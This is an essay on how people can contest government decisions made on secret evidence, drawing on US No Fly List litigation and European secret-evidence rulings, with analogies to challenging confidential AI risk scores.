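# Contesting AI judgments when the evidence is secret: lessons from watchlist and secret-evidence litigation

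## What does it mean to contest a judgment when the evidence is withheld?

Governments sometimes keep people off aircraft, detain them, deport them or freeze their assets on evidence that those people may not see. Courts in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Europe have spent much of the time since September 2001 working out what officials must tell such a person, who may argue on the person's behalf, and what a judge can do if the evidence is weak. A similar problem arises when an AI system produces a conclusion about someone and its owner keeps the data or the model confidential. The secret-evidence cases are older and better documented, so they are a sensible place to start.

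In 2019 Saad bin Khalid, a US citizen of Pakistani descent, tried to fly from Pakistan to the United States and could not board. He applied to the government's redress programme, and in January 2022 he received an unclassified summary, which contains what the government thinks it can release about classified evidence. The summary cited officials' concerns about his association with an unnamed terrorist organisation and about his candour when the FBI questioned him in 2012 about his contacts and activities in Pakistan since 2008. Khalid was 16 or 17 at the interview and about 12 at the start of the period it covered. His lawyer replied that Khalid had been a minor, had answered truthfully as far as he could recall, had no links to foreign terrorists, and had no wish or ability to commit terrorism. Eleven weeks later the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) kept him on the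 No Fly List. A federal appeals court upheld that order in *Saad bin Khalid v. Transportation Security Administration* (Judge Pillard, 2026), after the judges had read part of the record that Khalid and his lawyer could not see.

The lawyer probably could not have written much else. Someone accused of an unspecified association with an unspecified group can deny it, but a guilty person would send the same denial.

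### The parts of contestability

Contestability here means a person's practical ability to challenge a decision about them and have it changed if it is wrong. *Challenging the Machine*, written for Lawfare by the organisers of a 2024 workshop on government AI, defines it as a right to know why the government is making a decision, together with an opportunity to challenge it that suits the person's capacities and circumstances. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The paper distinguishes this from justification, which concerns whether anyone should use a given model at all, and from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better result next time. Khalid was not seeking recourse, in the form of advice on how to behave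 so that he could fly in future, because he said the government was wrong about him.

Huang and Grote also distinguish information good enough to trigger a review from information good enough to overturn the decision, and they accept the lower standard. That may be reasonable for ordinary automated decisions, but it is too low when the evidence is secret, because getting a review is easy. Khalid got one by filling in an application, but he could not give the reviewer a reason to change the result. This is why the definition above includes the words "have it changed".

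That ability has several parts. English administrative law long ago developed two requirements under the name of natural justice, which Barak-Erez and Waxman (2009), in *Secret Evidence and the Due Process of Terrorist Detentions*, set out as the common root of the systems they compare. The person must have a proper opportunity to be heard, which includes learning of the hearing and of the evidence, and whoever decides must be disinterested and unbiased. Unpacked, this yields four things:

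- notice, meaning that someone tells the person that a decision exists and that they may challenge it;
- reasons, in enough detail to answer;
- a chance to reply before the matter is closed;
- a decision-maker independent of whoever made the original judgment.

Contesting a judgment also requires relief that takes effect. A finding in someone's favour does little good if another agency still has the old entry, and watchlist data are shared widely. *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, lists passports, visas, security clearances, firearms checks and traffic stops among the data's uses. One of its recommendations was that the National Counterterrorism Center set time frames for removing and correcting the records of Americans in its own database.

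Secrecy causes harm early in this sequence. A person who isn't given reasons can still reply, but only by guessing at the case against them, so the independent decision-maker gets an informed account from only one side.

### Why governments withhold evidence

The usual justification for withholding evidence is the need to protect sources and methods. Barak-Erez and Waxman give the example of a detention hearing in which the key information comes from an informant high inside al-Qaeda, or from a foreign intelligence service whose government cannot risk admitting that it is helping. Disclosure could get the informant killed or end the cooperation. The same concern applies when an agency feeds such intelligence to an AI system, but it does not obviously apply to a system that scores people from tax returns.

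Officials also worry that an adversary who collects enough details, such as dates and place names, can work out who is informing or which channel the government has tapped, even though each detail may be harmless alone. American lawyers call this the mosaic theory, and the Supreme Court accepted a version of it in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The argument is hard to test because it justifies withholding the very items that look harmless. Similarly, someone who can put many questions to an AI model may be able to reconstruct how it decides, even though each answer reveals very little.

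Another argument for secrecy is the risk of evasion. GAO reports the government's view that people who learn they are on the watchlist may change their behaviour, avoid detection and destroy evidence. Agencies that use automated systems to find fraud can make the same argument about the features their models rely on. But the argument applies only to features that people can change. Huang and Grote point out that the characteristics a decision-maker may not lawfully use, such as race or age, tend to be ones people cannot change at will. If so, the risk of evasion is a poor reason to hide whether a system relied on them.

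Trade secrecy plays little part in the watchlist cases but a large part in disputes over automated decisions, because private contractors build many of the automated systems. The Lawfare contributors count it among the main obstacles to contesting these decisions and recommend that governments forbid contractors to use it to block challenges. Third parties' privacy matters in both settings, because evidence about a suspect's associations is also evidence about the associates, and a model's training data contain the records of people who have no part in the dispute.

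Institutions can also have a less respectable motive for secrecy. They can lose public trust or a lawsuit when a person finds an error in a decision, and Huang and Grote observe that this can give them an incentive to mask the error. An outsider who cannot see the material cannot tell whether it was withheld to protect a genuine secret or to avoid embarrassment. In Khalid's case the government invoked law-enforcement privilege, TSA's own category of "sensitive security information" and formal classification. Officials supplied detailed declarations for the privileged and sensitive material but made no specific representations about the classified material, and the judges satisfied themselves by reading it.

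### Weighing fairness against security

In the United States the Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. How much process is due depends on a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped without first holding a hearing. The Supreme Court held that he was not entitled to one beforehand. In reaching that result it told courts to weigh:

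1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong result, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the burden that those safeguards would impose.

The test can be written as an inequality: a new safeguard is due when Δ*p* × *V* > *C*, where *V* is the value of what the person stands to lose, Δ*p* is how much the safeguard would lower the chance of error, and *C* is the burden it would place on the government. No court calculates this, but the inequality shows what a judge needs to know. Secrecy makes Δ*p* and *C* hard to assess. The person asking for more disclosure has to show that it would reduce errors, but cannot point to a mistake in evidence they have never read. The burden of disclosure includes harm to intelligence work, which only the government can describe.

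A person must also have a protected interest before a court does any weighing. Several courts have found such an interest in international travel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Databases and the No Fly List*, a 2016 briefing for members of Congress. Reputation alone does not qualify, and Pillard rejected that part of Khalid's claim because Khalid had not tied the stigma to the loss of a recognised legal right or status.

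Pillard followed an earlier decision of the same court in weighing the factors. She accepted that the private interest was significant, described national security as an interest of the highest order, and noted that Khalid could still travel by other means. Since he lives in Pakistan, he would presumably have to travel to the United States by ship. The opinion does not separately estimate the risk of error or what another safeguard might add, although these make up the middle factor of the test. The Ninth Circuit had weighed the same factors in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019) and also found the No Fly procedures adequate for the plaintiffs before it.

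European courts start from a different idea, that a right has a core which no competing interest can outweigh. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any limitation on a right to respect its essence. The European Court of Human Rights, which belongs to a separate system, applied similar thinking to secret evidence in *A v. United Kingdom* (2009), a case about the detention of terrorism suspects. The judges accepted that fairness varies with the circumstances and that a government need not disclose everything. But they held that a detention fails the test if the open material contains only general assertions and the decision rests on closed material, which the detainee may not see. Later that year the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in *AF* that suspects facing serious restrictions on their liberty must be told at least the essence of the case against them, in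 a statement lawyers call a gist.

This approach still involves some balancing, since judges decide how large the core is and can make it small when the security interest looks big. But the consequences differ. Under a pure balancing test, a sufficiently weighty secret can reduce disclosure to nothing. Where a core exists, a government that will not disclose it has to give up the evidence or the measure. Barak-Erez and Waxman find a baseline of this sort in the United States, Britain, Canada and Israel, but they study long-term detention, where the individual has most to lose. For the No Fly List, according to GAO, the government gives its reasons only "where possible", which does not guarantee a minimum.

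### How the watchlist works

The watchlist is the US government's central database of known and suspected terrorists. An entry begins with a nomination from an intelligence or law-enforcement agency. Nominations related to international terrorism go to the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps a classified store of identities and the derogatory information about each. In purely domestic terrorism cases, the FBI investigates and nominates on its own. Both kinds of nomination then go to the Threat Screening Center, a multi-agency body that the FBI administers and that was called the Terrorist Screening Center until March 2025. Its staff accept or reject every nomination.

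A watchlist record must contain enough identifying detail for a screener to match a traveller to it, and the case must normally meet a standard of reasonable suspicion. The Congressional Research Service describes this standard as requiring "articulable facts" which, with rational inferences from them, reasonably warrant the conclusion that the person is known or suspected to be involved in terrorism. This is far less than proof. The executive branch adopted the standard as its own policy, without an act of Congress.

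The Center then exports parts of the list to the agencies that need them. The exported records hold names, birth dates and biometric data, without the intelligence behind them, so an official who acts on a match may know no more about the reasons than the traveller does. TSA compares airline passengers with the lists before they fly. What a match means depends on where in the watchlist the person sits. GAO gives the position for US persons, a term that covers citizens, nationals and lawful permanent residents:

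| Part of the watchlist | Standard for inclusion | Possible effects |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | Reasonable suspicion, plus a threat of terrorism against an aircraft, the homeland or a US government facility abroad, or a threat of violent terrorism from someone capable of it | No boarding of flights to, from, within or over the United States |
| Selectee List | Reasonable suspicion, plus criteria the government keeps secret | Extra screening; sometimes an air marshal on the flight |
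| Expanded Selectee List | Reasonable suspicion | Much the same as for the Selectee List |
| Other known or suspected terrorists | Reasonable suspicion | For permanent residents, trouble with naturalisation or entry |
| Watchlist exceptions | Less than reasonable suspicion, but a connection to a known or suspected terrorist | Loss of some travel benefits; closer immigration checks for permanent residents |

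Officials have departed from these standards under pressure. After a man tried to blow up an airliner over the United States on Christmas Day 2009, they moved some people onto the No Fly List without information that those people were personally involved in terrorism. According to the Congressional Research Service, the review of these additions took more than two years.

Travellers challenge their treatment through the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program, or DHS TRIP. Until 2015, applicants received a letter that neither confirmed nor denied any listing and gave no reasons. A federal district court found that process inadequate in 2014, and the government replaced it with a staged process. Now, when a US person who was denied boarding because of the No Fly List applies, TSA asks the Center whether the person is on the list. TSA then confirms the person's status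 in a letter and offers more information. If the traveller requests it, TSA and the Center prepare an unclassified summary that identifies the criterion officials applied and, where possible, the evidence. The traveller may respond. The Center reviews the response and either removes the No Fly designation or sends a recommendation to the TSA Administrator, who can keep the person on the list, remove them or return the case to the Center. A federal appeals court can review the Administrator's order.

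The arrangement offers little independent review. The Center that approved the listing is also the first to judge the reply, and Pillard observed that the Administrator's findings in Khalid's case closely followed the Center's recommendation. Her court had no jurisdiction over the Center.

### Four things that may be hidden

A government or company that relies on "secret evidence" may be hiding the facts, the source, the rule or the reasoning, and hiding each one blocks a different reply.

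The facts are what the person has supposedly done, such as whom they met, where and when. Khalid learned almost none of this. Pillard's opinion cites a traveller named Tarhuni who was told more. Officials said they were concerned about the nature and purpose of his travel to Libya in 2011 and 2012. That was specific enough for him to answer with a detailed account of what he had done there, and the government took him off the list, relying partly on that account.

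A person who knows the source of the evidence can attack that source's reliability. Khalid suspected that the case against him came from his estranged mother, and his lawyers argued that her statements were inherently unreliable. This was his best argument if he had guessed correctly, but the judges did not tell him whether he had, so he may have been rebutting someone who had never accused him. Sometimes a government cannot reveal a fact without revealing its source, for example when only two people were in the room.

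The rule is the standard that officials apply to the facts. People who don't know the rule can't argue that their conduct falls outside it, and anyone on the Selectee List is still in that position. But claims that a rule must stay secret deserve some suspicion. In 2016 the Congressional Research Service described the No Fly criteria as sensitive information that the government had not released, and GAO now publishes them in a table.

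Reasoning connects the facts to the rule. Khalid knew the criterion officials applied to him, which was whether he posed a threat of violent terrorism and was "operationally capable" of it. He also knew that they doubted his candour in an interview he gave as a teenager. The summary did not explain how those doubts led them to conclude that he met the criterion. With some AI systems, even the officials who act on a conclusion may be unable to explain how the facts led to it.

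In an automated decision, the facts are the data about the person, the source is where those data came from, the rule is the criterion or cut-off score, and the reasoning is the model's computation. The grounds for secrecy apply to some of these more than others. An informant's safety is a reason to withhold the source and any facts that would expose it, but seldom the rule. A developer's trade secret may cover the model, but it is no reason to withhold the data the model received about the person.

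## Must people be told that a judgment about them exists?

Saad bin Khalid knew that he was on the No Fly List because officials had confirmed it, which they would not have done before 2015. Until then, according to The Intercept (2015), people could learn whether the government would let them fly only by going to the airport and trying to board. Those who were refused could complain to DHS TRIP, which would write back without telling them whether they were on any list. Thirteen Americans sued over those letters.

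### Latif v. Holder

All thirteen were US citizens whom airlines had turned away after January 2009, and four had served in the armed forces. Ayman Latif, a former Marine living in Egypt, lost disability benefits of $899 a month because he could not fly home for the medical evaluations. Steven Washburn's flight from London to Mexico City turned back after more than three hours. Stephen Persaud spent nine days travelling by boat and train from the Caribbean to California to be home for the birth of his second child.

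Airline staff, or FBI agents in interviews, had already told several of the plaintiffs that they were on the list. Some agents had offered to help them get off it in return for information. The government did not contest these accounts for the purposes of the ruling, yet its official letters neither confirmed nor denied that the plaintiffs were listed.

The letters gave no assurance about future flights either. Some travellers could go on to a federal appeals court, but the government would show its file to the judges and not to the traveller, and would still not confirm a listing. A traveller could lose the case without finding out whether they had been listed.

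On 24 June 2014, in *Latif v. Holder*, Judge Anna Brown of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon held that this process violated the Fifth Amendment. She weighed the three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge*. The ban heavily burdened international travel, and the government's interest in security, taken alone, was just as weighty. The risk of error decided the case. Officials could list someone on reasonable suspicion after hearing only one side. Such a low threshold might be tolerable if listed people could correct the record afterwards, but they can't do that without knowing what it is about. Brown quoted the Ninth Circuit's warning, in an earlier case about a charity's frozen assets, that "simple factual errors" could survive even where there was an easy explanation.

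The government replied that it updated the watchlist daily and audited it regularly, and that courts could catch any remaining errors. Brown pointed to Rahinah Ibrahim, whom officials had put on the No Fly List in 2004 by a mistake that nobody discovered until 2013. Brown also doubted that court review would fix such errors, since judges would apply the same low standard to the same one-sided file. In the comparable cases about charities and pilots, agencies had mostly handed over at least some material, but these plaintiffs had received nothing. Brown also cited a federal court in Ohio, which said notice has to come from the government because "it alone knows what it believes".

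She let the government design the new process but required it to tell the plaintiffs their status and give reasons detailed enough for them to submit relevant evidence. Officials could still withhold information in a particular case, as long as a court could review that decision.

In October the Justice Department lawyer Amy Powell (2014) sent the plaintiffs' lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) a letter naming seven clients who were "not currently on the No Fly List". She would say nothing about past or future travel. The seven could fly, but they did not learn whether they had ever been on the list or what had changed. The other six could infer that they were on the list because the letter did not name them. Common Dreams (2014) quoted the ACLU's Noa Yachot, who called this the government's first confirmation that anyone was on the list, "albeit through negative implication".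 The six then received unclassified summaries of the reasons for their listing, according to the ACLU's case history, *Kashem, et al. v. Barr, et al*.

In April 2015 the government offered a similar process to others, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice Regarding Revisions to DHS TRIP Procedures* (2015). It covers only US persons who bought a ticket, could not board and are still on the No Fly List after officials review their complaint. This excludes foreigners and anyone the review removes from the list. People who only suspect they are listed still have to buy a ticket and go to the airport. The Oregon court nevertheless found in its *Opinion and Order* (2016) that the new procedure met most of Brown's requirements in principle, and the Ninth Circuit upheld it in *Kashem v. Barr*.

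### Where notice still stops

The 2015 changes did not help people on the Selectee List, who may fly after extra screening. Halil Demir, a naturalised US citizen who runs an international aid organisation called the Zakat Foundation of America, believes he is on the list. The government has cleared him to attend some official events, but TSA has put him through extended screening since 2016. He complained to DHS TRIP five times between 2016 and 2022, and each time the department closed the case and sent a form letter that neither confirmed nor denied that he was listed. His best evidence is that his name appears on copies of the Selectee List that a hacker obtained from a US airline.

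The US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit ruled in *Demir v. Mullin* on 4 August 2026, ten years after Demir's extra screening began. It held that he could challenge his alleged listing in a district court but had to start his challenge to DHS TRIP in an appeals court, because different agencies control the list and the redress programme. The judges did not decide whether the Constitution entitles him to an answer. One judge wrote separately that it was unclear what the official record contained beyond the letters Demir already had.

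Aly Abdellatif got further, obtaining a ruling on part of his complaint, but still did not find out whether he was on a watchlist. He is an Egyptian citizen married to an American, and the couple say that officials always single out their family for extra screening. He asked DHS TRIP to correct his records in May 2019. More than a year later, TSA replied that it had made any corrections it found necessary, without saying whether it had made any. His petition to the federal appeals court in Washington argued that the programme resolves confusion between people with similar names but never checks whether the underlying information is true.

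In *Aly Abdellatif v. DHS*, decided on 26 July 2024, Chief Judge Srinivasan rejected a family's due process challenge. The court dismissed the part of the claim about the Selectee List because TSA cannot remove anyone from it. On TSA's own screening lists, Srinivasan relied on sworn statements that officials correct substantive errors, and on a sealed file that he said supported those statements. He added that the court would neither confirm nor deny that the family had ever been on a watchlist. The family's lawyers had argued that TSA was not correcting errors, but not that due process required more even if it was, so the court did not have to decide whether keeping people's watchlist status from them was lawful.

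### The argument for neither confirming nor denying

No statute requires that silence. Congress told TSA to create a way for travellers to appeal and correct errors, and the regulations require a "timely written response" without prescribing its contents. The refusal to answer is a general policy, which reaches well beyond airports: GAO reports that the FBI instructs police officers not to tell motorists whether they may be on the watchlist. The reasoning behind it goes roughly like this:

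1. Someone involved in terrorism who learns of a listing will change their behaviour.
2. So officials should not confirm that anyone is on the list.
3. If officials told everyone else that they were not on it, people who got no answer would know that they were.
4. So officials must give everyone the same non-answer.

Telling people that they are on a watchlist could well change the behaviour of a suspect who has noticed nothing. It would make much less difference to one whom an airline has just turned away on government orders, because suspicion is enough to make a plotter careful. After a refused boarding, a letter of confirmation from TSA therefore helps innocent travellers far more than guilty ones, since it is hard to appeal against a decision that officials will not admit to having made.

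Extra screening is harder to interpret. Srinivasan recorded the government's statement that TSA picks the vast majority of these passengers at random, so a traveller can learn almost nothing from one search, but a good deal from a long run of them. If TSA picked one passenger in ten at random, the chance of being picked on ten flights in a row would be one in ten billion. A patient plotter could run this test for the price of the tickets. The test would not reveal whether the cause was a terrorism listing, some other screening rule or a confusion of names, so the policy does protect that information. It is difficult to judge from outside whether protecting it justifies the burden on Demir.

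The worry about telling people that they are *not* listed is sound, because doing so can reveal who is. GAO counted roughly 20,000 complaints to DHS TRIP from US persons between December 2021 and September 2023, of which about 180 ended with the person still on the watchlist in some form. If nearly everyone gets the same letter, about 0.9 per cent of the letters go to a listed person. If officials told everyone else that they were not listed, anyone who still got the uninformative letter could infer that they were. Powell's letter had this effect in 2014, when it told seven people that they were not listed and so exposed the six she had not named.

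But the government lost little secrecy over those six, because all of them had already been unable to board. A silence that reveals information does harm only if the information itself does harm, and that depends on whether the claim about tipping people off is right. The 2015 exception largely fits this reasoning, since the government now confirms a No Fly listing only to people who have in effect discovered it. Demir's lawyers could argue that someone who has read his own name on a leaked copy of the list is in much the same position. The government could answer that confirming leaks would make them more valuable, and that it cannot make an exception for every traveller who claims to have seen one.

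### Telling people later

The American policy treats secrecy as permanent, while European courts have been more inclined to ask when it can end. The leading case is *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), in which a Russian editor challenged a system that gave the security service direct access to mobile-phone traffic. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that a government cannot warn people while it is listening to them, and that some threats last for years after it stops. It therefore concluded that failing to tell people afterwards does not automatically breach their rights, but that the authorities should inform them once the surveillance has ended and they can do so without jeopardising its purpose.

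As an alternative, the court allowed states to let anyone who suspects surveillance bring a complaint without first proving it, which Britain does through a tribunal. Russia offered neither. Its authorities never had to notify anyone, and people usually learned of an interception only if prosecutors used the material against them. A person who asked for information first had to show that the interception had taken place. The court found a violation of the right to private life. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar position on notice in *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), a case about police access to stored phone records.

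If an agency must tell people "when it is safe" but alone decides what is safe, it can easily put off telling them indefinitely. German law on intelligence interception limits this delay. If the authorities have not informed the person within twelve months after the interception ends, they need an independent commission's consent to wait longer, and the commission decides how long. It can release them from the duty only after five years, by a unanimous vote and under strict conditions.

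Something similar could work for people removed from the watchlist, and it would barely weaken the secrecy that protects the remaining entries. GAO's figures include 88 complaints that ended in removal. If officials had told those 88 people that they had been on the list and no longer were, 19,912 complainants would still have received the standard letter. About 180 of them, still 0.9 per cent, would have remained on the list. Officials could have good reasons to withhold the news in particular cases, for example if it would expose an informant or warn an associate who is still under investigation, and the European test allows for such exceptions.

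Delaying notice has a serious drawback, though. Someone who learns about a wiretap after it ends can seek redress, but a watchlist entry can restrict a person for years, and notice on removal comes too late to prevent any of that. Such notice also wouldn't help people whom officials wrongly keep on the list, who probably most need to contest their listing.

### Judgments that leave no trace

A traveler who is refused boarding can see that something has happened. Demir's listing, if he has one, was less obvious, and it took him years of travel and someone else's hack to gather his evidence. Many AI judgments would leave even less evidence. Suppose a system raises a visa applicant's risk score and the file moves to a slower queue. The applicant sees only a delay, which a backlog or a missing form could also cause. Most people can't look for a pattern across many results, as a frequent flyer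 can, because they apply for a given visa or benefit only once or twice. Comparing waiting times might reveal that a group is getting slower treatment, but it would not show any one applicant what caused their delay.

TSA was running a simple version of such a system when Abdellatif sued. Two of its programmes, Quiet Skies and Silent Partner, used rules about travel patterns instead of individual investigations to flag passengers who were not known or suspected terrorists. TSA also removed names automatically at regular intervals, so a passenger could be flagged and later removed without knowing it. Abdellatif blamed "bad algorithms" for his treatment and asked the court to order a review of them, but he could not show that any algorithm had flagged him.

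An undisclosed judgment is also hard to challenge in an American federal court. Srinivasan followed the Supreme Court's ruling in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that storing inaccurate information in a database is not, by itself, an injury for which someone can sue. Abdellatif could bring part of his case because he could point to airport searches. A person with a wrong risk score would have to identify a concrete harm and connect it to the score, which is very difficult without knowing that the score exists.

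Every other safeguard depends on people knowing that a judgment about them exists. A right to reasons is useless to someone who does not know there is anything to ask about, and even a judge with full access to the secret file will not review it unless someone files a case. The European alternative of letting people complain on suspicion does not help those who suspect nothing. DHS TRIP waits for complaints, which works tolerably when the prompt is an obvious event, such as being stopped at a boarding gate. If a score quietly changes how an agency handles a file, the agency would have to notify the person.

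Some laws on automated decisions require that people be told a judgment about them exists, usually with exceptions for security work. Notifying people every time a score moved would be useless, so it makes more sense to notify them when the agency treats them differently, such as by refusing them, adding a check or moving them to the slower queue. Software can log that change as it happens and set a date for telling the person, even if the notice has to be delayed.

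## How much of the reasons must be disclosed?

People who know they are on a list can do little about it unless they also know why. After *Latif*, American officials had to give listed travellers some reasons, but the ruling did not settle how many or in how much detail. American judges weigh the individual's interests against the government's and have sometimes accepted a single sentence, while European judges protect a minimum of disclosure and have required more than that sentence for the most serious measures.

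### When silence is unlawful

In February 2004 the US Treasury froze the assets of a Muslim charity in Oregon, part of the international Al Haramain Islamic Foundation, while officials investigated whether it supported terrorism. For seven months they gave no reasons. They handed over some unclassified documents without explaining their relevance and asked for a copy of a Koran. The charity had to guess what worried them, and it correctly identified a $150,000 cheque to Chechens but mistakenly thought its distribution of Korans was also a concern.

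Officials then formally designated the charity as a supporter of terrorism and issued a press release that mentioned the Chechens. In 2008 they added two reasons, saying that two men, Al-Aqil and Al-Buthe, each owned or controlled the charity. Al-Aqil had left the board almost a year before the freeze. Al-Buthe, who was himself on the Treasury's list, swore that he would have resigned if he had known that his listing counted against the charity. He had assumed that the charity counted against him. This did not persuade the judges, because he stayed on the board after he found out. Still, these were simple facts about who ran the charity, and the charity could have raised them years earlier if officials had said what worried them.

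In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that this treatment violated the Fifth Amendment. The judges accepted that national security might sometimes justify withholding reasons from a charity, but the Treasury had not argued that it did in this case. It had argued that writing reasons for everyone on its list would be too much work, and that the charity had partly guessed the reasons anyway. The judges noted that very few listed people ever asked for reasons, and held that a chance to guess them does not replace notice. They also held that the Treasury should have tried to reduce the unfairness of using classified evidence, for example by summarising it.

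The charity nevertheless stayed on the list. The Ninth Circuit required it to show that being given proper reasons would plausibly have changed the result. The judges had read the classified file and were confident that it would not have. According to the Charity & Security Network, the government decided in June 2012 not to ask the Supreme Court to review the case.

### What the *Kashem* plaintiffs were told

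The Ninth Circuit returned to the subject in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), the last stage of the lawsuit that began as *Latif*. The four remaining plaintiffs were all US citizens on the No Fly List. Each had received a letter under the new procedure. The judges described the letters without saying which plaintiff had received which, and stressed that the allegations were unproven and that the men disputed them.

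Officials told one man that he had distributed lectures by the cleric Anwar al-Aulaqi, emailed him once, and posted on his website in favour of bombing Jewish settlements. They told a second that, after the Kenyan military arrested him in 2007, he had admitted to weapons training and fighting in Somalia. A third had supposedly acknowledged during 12 FBI interviews that he joined and trained with an armed group there. The fourth man's letter contained one sentence of reasons, which cited concerns about the "nature and purpose" of his 2010 trip to Yemen.

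All four replied and asked for more. The Ninth Circuit turned down every request, although most of the rules it laid down along the way were fairly generous:

| What the men asked for | The rule the judges stated | Why the request failed |
|---|---|---|
| A higher standard than reasonable suspicion | Reasonable suspicion is enough | Congress told TSA to stop people who "may be a threat", and so accepted some errors |
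| All the reasons | Officials must give them, subject to a security exception | The missing reasons fell within the exception, and knowing them would not have helped |
| The evidence itself | Officials must generally disclose unclassified evidence; the exception covers classified evidence | Summaries were enough, or withholding the originals did no harm |
| Evidence in their favour | The same rule applies as for evidence against them | The trial judge had checked what officials withheld and accepted their explanation |
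| A live hearing with cross-examination | Some cases may require one | Questioning witnesses could expose sources and methods |
| Access for a lawyer with a security clearance | Courts should use this where it is appropriate | The record did not show that any of the men had such a lawyer, and the other measures were enough |

Under the security exception, officials may withhold a reason only if it is classified and "truly implicates national security", and only if they have no reasonable way to reduce the unfairness without harming security. Providing a summary or showing the material to a security-cleared lawyer would reduce the unfairness. If officials rely on the exception, a court should make them explain what they withheld, why they withheld it, and why no less drastic measure would do. The judges wanted this explanation from a witness with personal knowledge and said courts should examine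 it critically.

The test is demanding as written, but the judges applied it by reading the classified filings. Their opinion could not explain publicly why the man who had travelled to Yemen was entitled to no more than the one sentence he had been given. They held that even a summary would risk exposing cooperating witnesses or other sensitive information. They also wrote that the government had not withheld "the sole or predominant reason" for the listings. That is hard to reconcile with his letter, unless the trip itself was the predominant reason.

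The refusal of a live hearing is also open to criticism. One of the men apparently did not deny making the statements attributed to him, but said they were coerced while he was detained in Kenya and Ethiopia. A written denial is a poor way to settle whether an interrogation was coercive, and a hearing would have let his lawyer question the agents who were in the room. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that the listings depended partly on credibility, disputed facts and hearsay, but thought written replies were sufficient because the summaries were specific enough for the men to deny or answer the allegations.

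The judges said they were not deciding whether the same procedures would be adequate in another case. They also left open whether the Constitution might sometimes require a milder restriction than a complete ban on flying.

### Rules about what someone might do

The No Fly criteria concern future conduct, and they do not specify which friendships, journeys or online posts count against a person. The four men argued that this made the criteria unconstitutionally vague. American law requires such rules to give ordinary people fair notice of what they cover and to limit officials' discretion. The men also complained that officials could rely on lawful conduct, that nobody had defined how big a "threat" had to be, and that predictions of terrorism are unreliable.

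The Ninth Circuit replied that American courts routinely act on predictions about crime. The Supreme Court had allowed judges to detain juveniles before trial if they posed a serious risk of offending, and Texas juries to consider a murderer's future dangerousness when deciding on a death sentence. The plaintiffs objected that the people in those cases had lawyers, evidence and hearings, and that a court had already found probable cause against them or convicted them. The judges thought these differences had more to do with procedure, and with whether the listings were justified, than with vagueness.

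The judges did accept that it was "a valid concern" that the criteria didn't specify conduct, but they asked only whether the four men could have known that their own alleged conduct would arouse suspicion. Someone who trains with an armed group in Somalia presumably could. For the man with the one-sentence letter, the judges consulted the classified file and concluded that he too had fair notice. The reasoning is that he knows what he did in Yemen, so he doesn't need the file to know whether it looked suspicious. This makes sense if the file is accurate, but if it describes things he never did, he had no notice of them, and the judges had heard only one side. Because they found the criteria clear enough for these four men, the judges declined to decide whether the criteria were too vague for others.

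The plaintiffs also offered evidence that the predictions don't work. James Austin, a sociologist who specialises in risk assessment in criminal justice, and Marc Sageman, a forensic psychiatrist and consultant to intelligence agencies, both said they knew of no method that could reliably predict terrorist activity. They also thought the redress procedure was too inaccurate to guard against a high risk of error. The Ninth Circuit mentioned this testimony in a footnote but never assessed it. The judges had said that the reliability objection belonged with the other claims, but they did not return to it when they discussed procedure, and they held that any challenge to the listings themselves had to start afresh in an appeals court. The men therefore lost without a ruling on whether anyone can make the prediction that put them on the list, which is the first question a person contesting an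 AI system's risk score would want answered.

### The European minimum

After September 2001, Britain detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial if it could not deport them. They could appeal to a special tribunal, which heard part of the evidence in their absence. In those closed hearings, each man had a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who argued for him but was not his own lawyer. Once the advocate had read the closed material, the two could not communicate without the tribunal's permission.

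Eleven of these men took their case against Britain to the European Court of Human Rights. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom*, decided in February 2009, they accepted that governments may sometimes keep evidence secret, but argued that a court must not rely on such evidence for a decisive point unless the detainee has been given at least the gist of it. The government replied that no right to disclosure is absolute and that the men already knew enough to defend themselves.

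The judges found no sign that Britain had been excessively secretive, but they still required that each man have a real chance to challenge the allegations. A special advocate can look for inconsistencies in the evidence, but usually only the client knows where he was on a given day and why. The client therefore has to know enough about the allegations to give the advocate "effective instructions". For example, a man accused of attending a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates could answer with an alibi or an innocent explanation, even without knowing who had accused him. Disclosing only general assertions was not enough if the decision rested "solely or to a decisive degree" on closed material.

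Four months later, nine judges of the House of Lords applied this ruling in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009). The case concerned control orders against three men, AF, AN and AE. These orders let the Home Secretary severely restrict the movements of someone reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism. The open case against AF was that he had links with Islamist extremists, and he had shown that his links with the people named in it were innocent. The main case against him was in the closed material. AN faced general allegations about planning attacks. Officials told AE that he had a "considerable jihadi pedigree" and had taken part in terrorist training and activities before he came to Britain.

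The House of Lords allowed all three appeals. Lord Phillips, who gave the leading judgment, held that a suspect need not learn the detail or the sources of the evidence, but must know enough about the allegations to give effective instructions. Otherwise the hearing is unfair, however strong the closed case is. The Strasbourg judges had already applied this principle in *A*, where the tribunal had relied solely on closed material against one of the detainees. They found his hearing unfair even though the tribunal thought the material could have no innocent explanation.

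### Statements that a person can answer

The pairs below show the difference between an adequate and an inadequate gist. The first two right-hand entries are invented or generalised, and the third adapts the cheque in the Oregon case.

| Too vague to answer | Answerable | Possible replies |
|---|---|---|
| "Association with a known terrorist organisation" | A meeting with a named member of the group, at a named café in Lahore, on 3 March 2011 | I was at work that day; he was my landlord; you have confused me with my cousin |
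| "Took part in terrorist training" | Attendance at a particular camp between two dates | I was in hospital; I was there as a journalist |
| "Financial support for terrorism" | A $150,000 payment to a named recipient | It paid for blankets, and here are the receipts |

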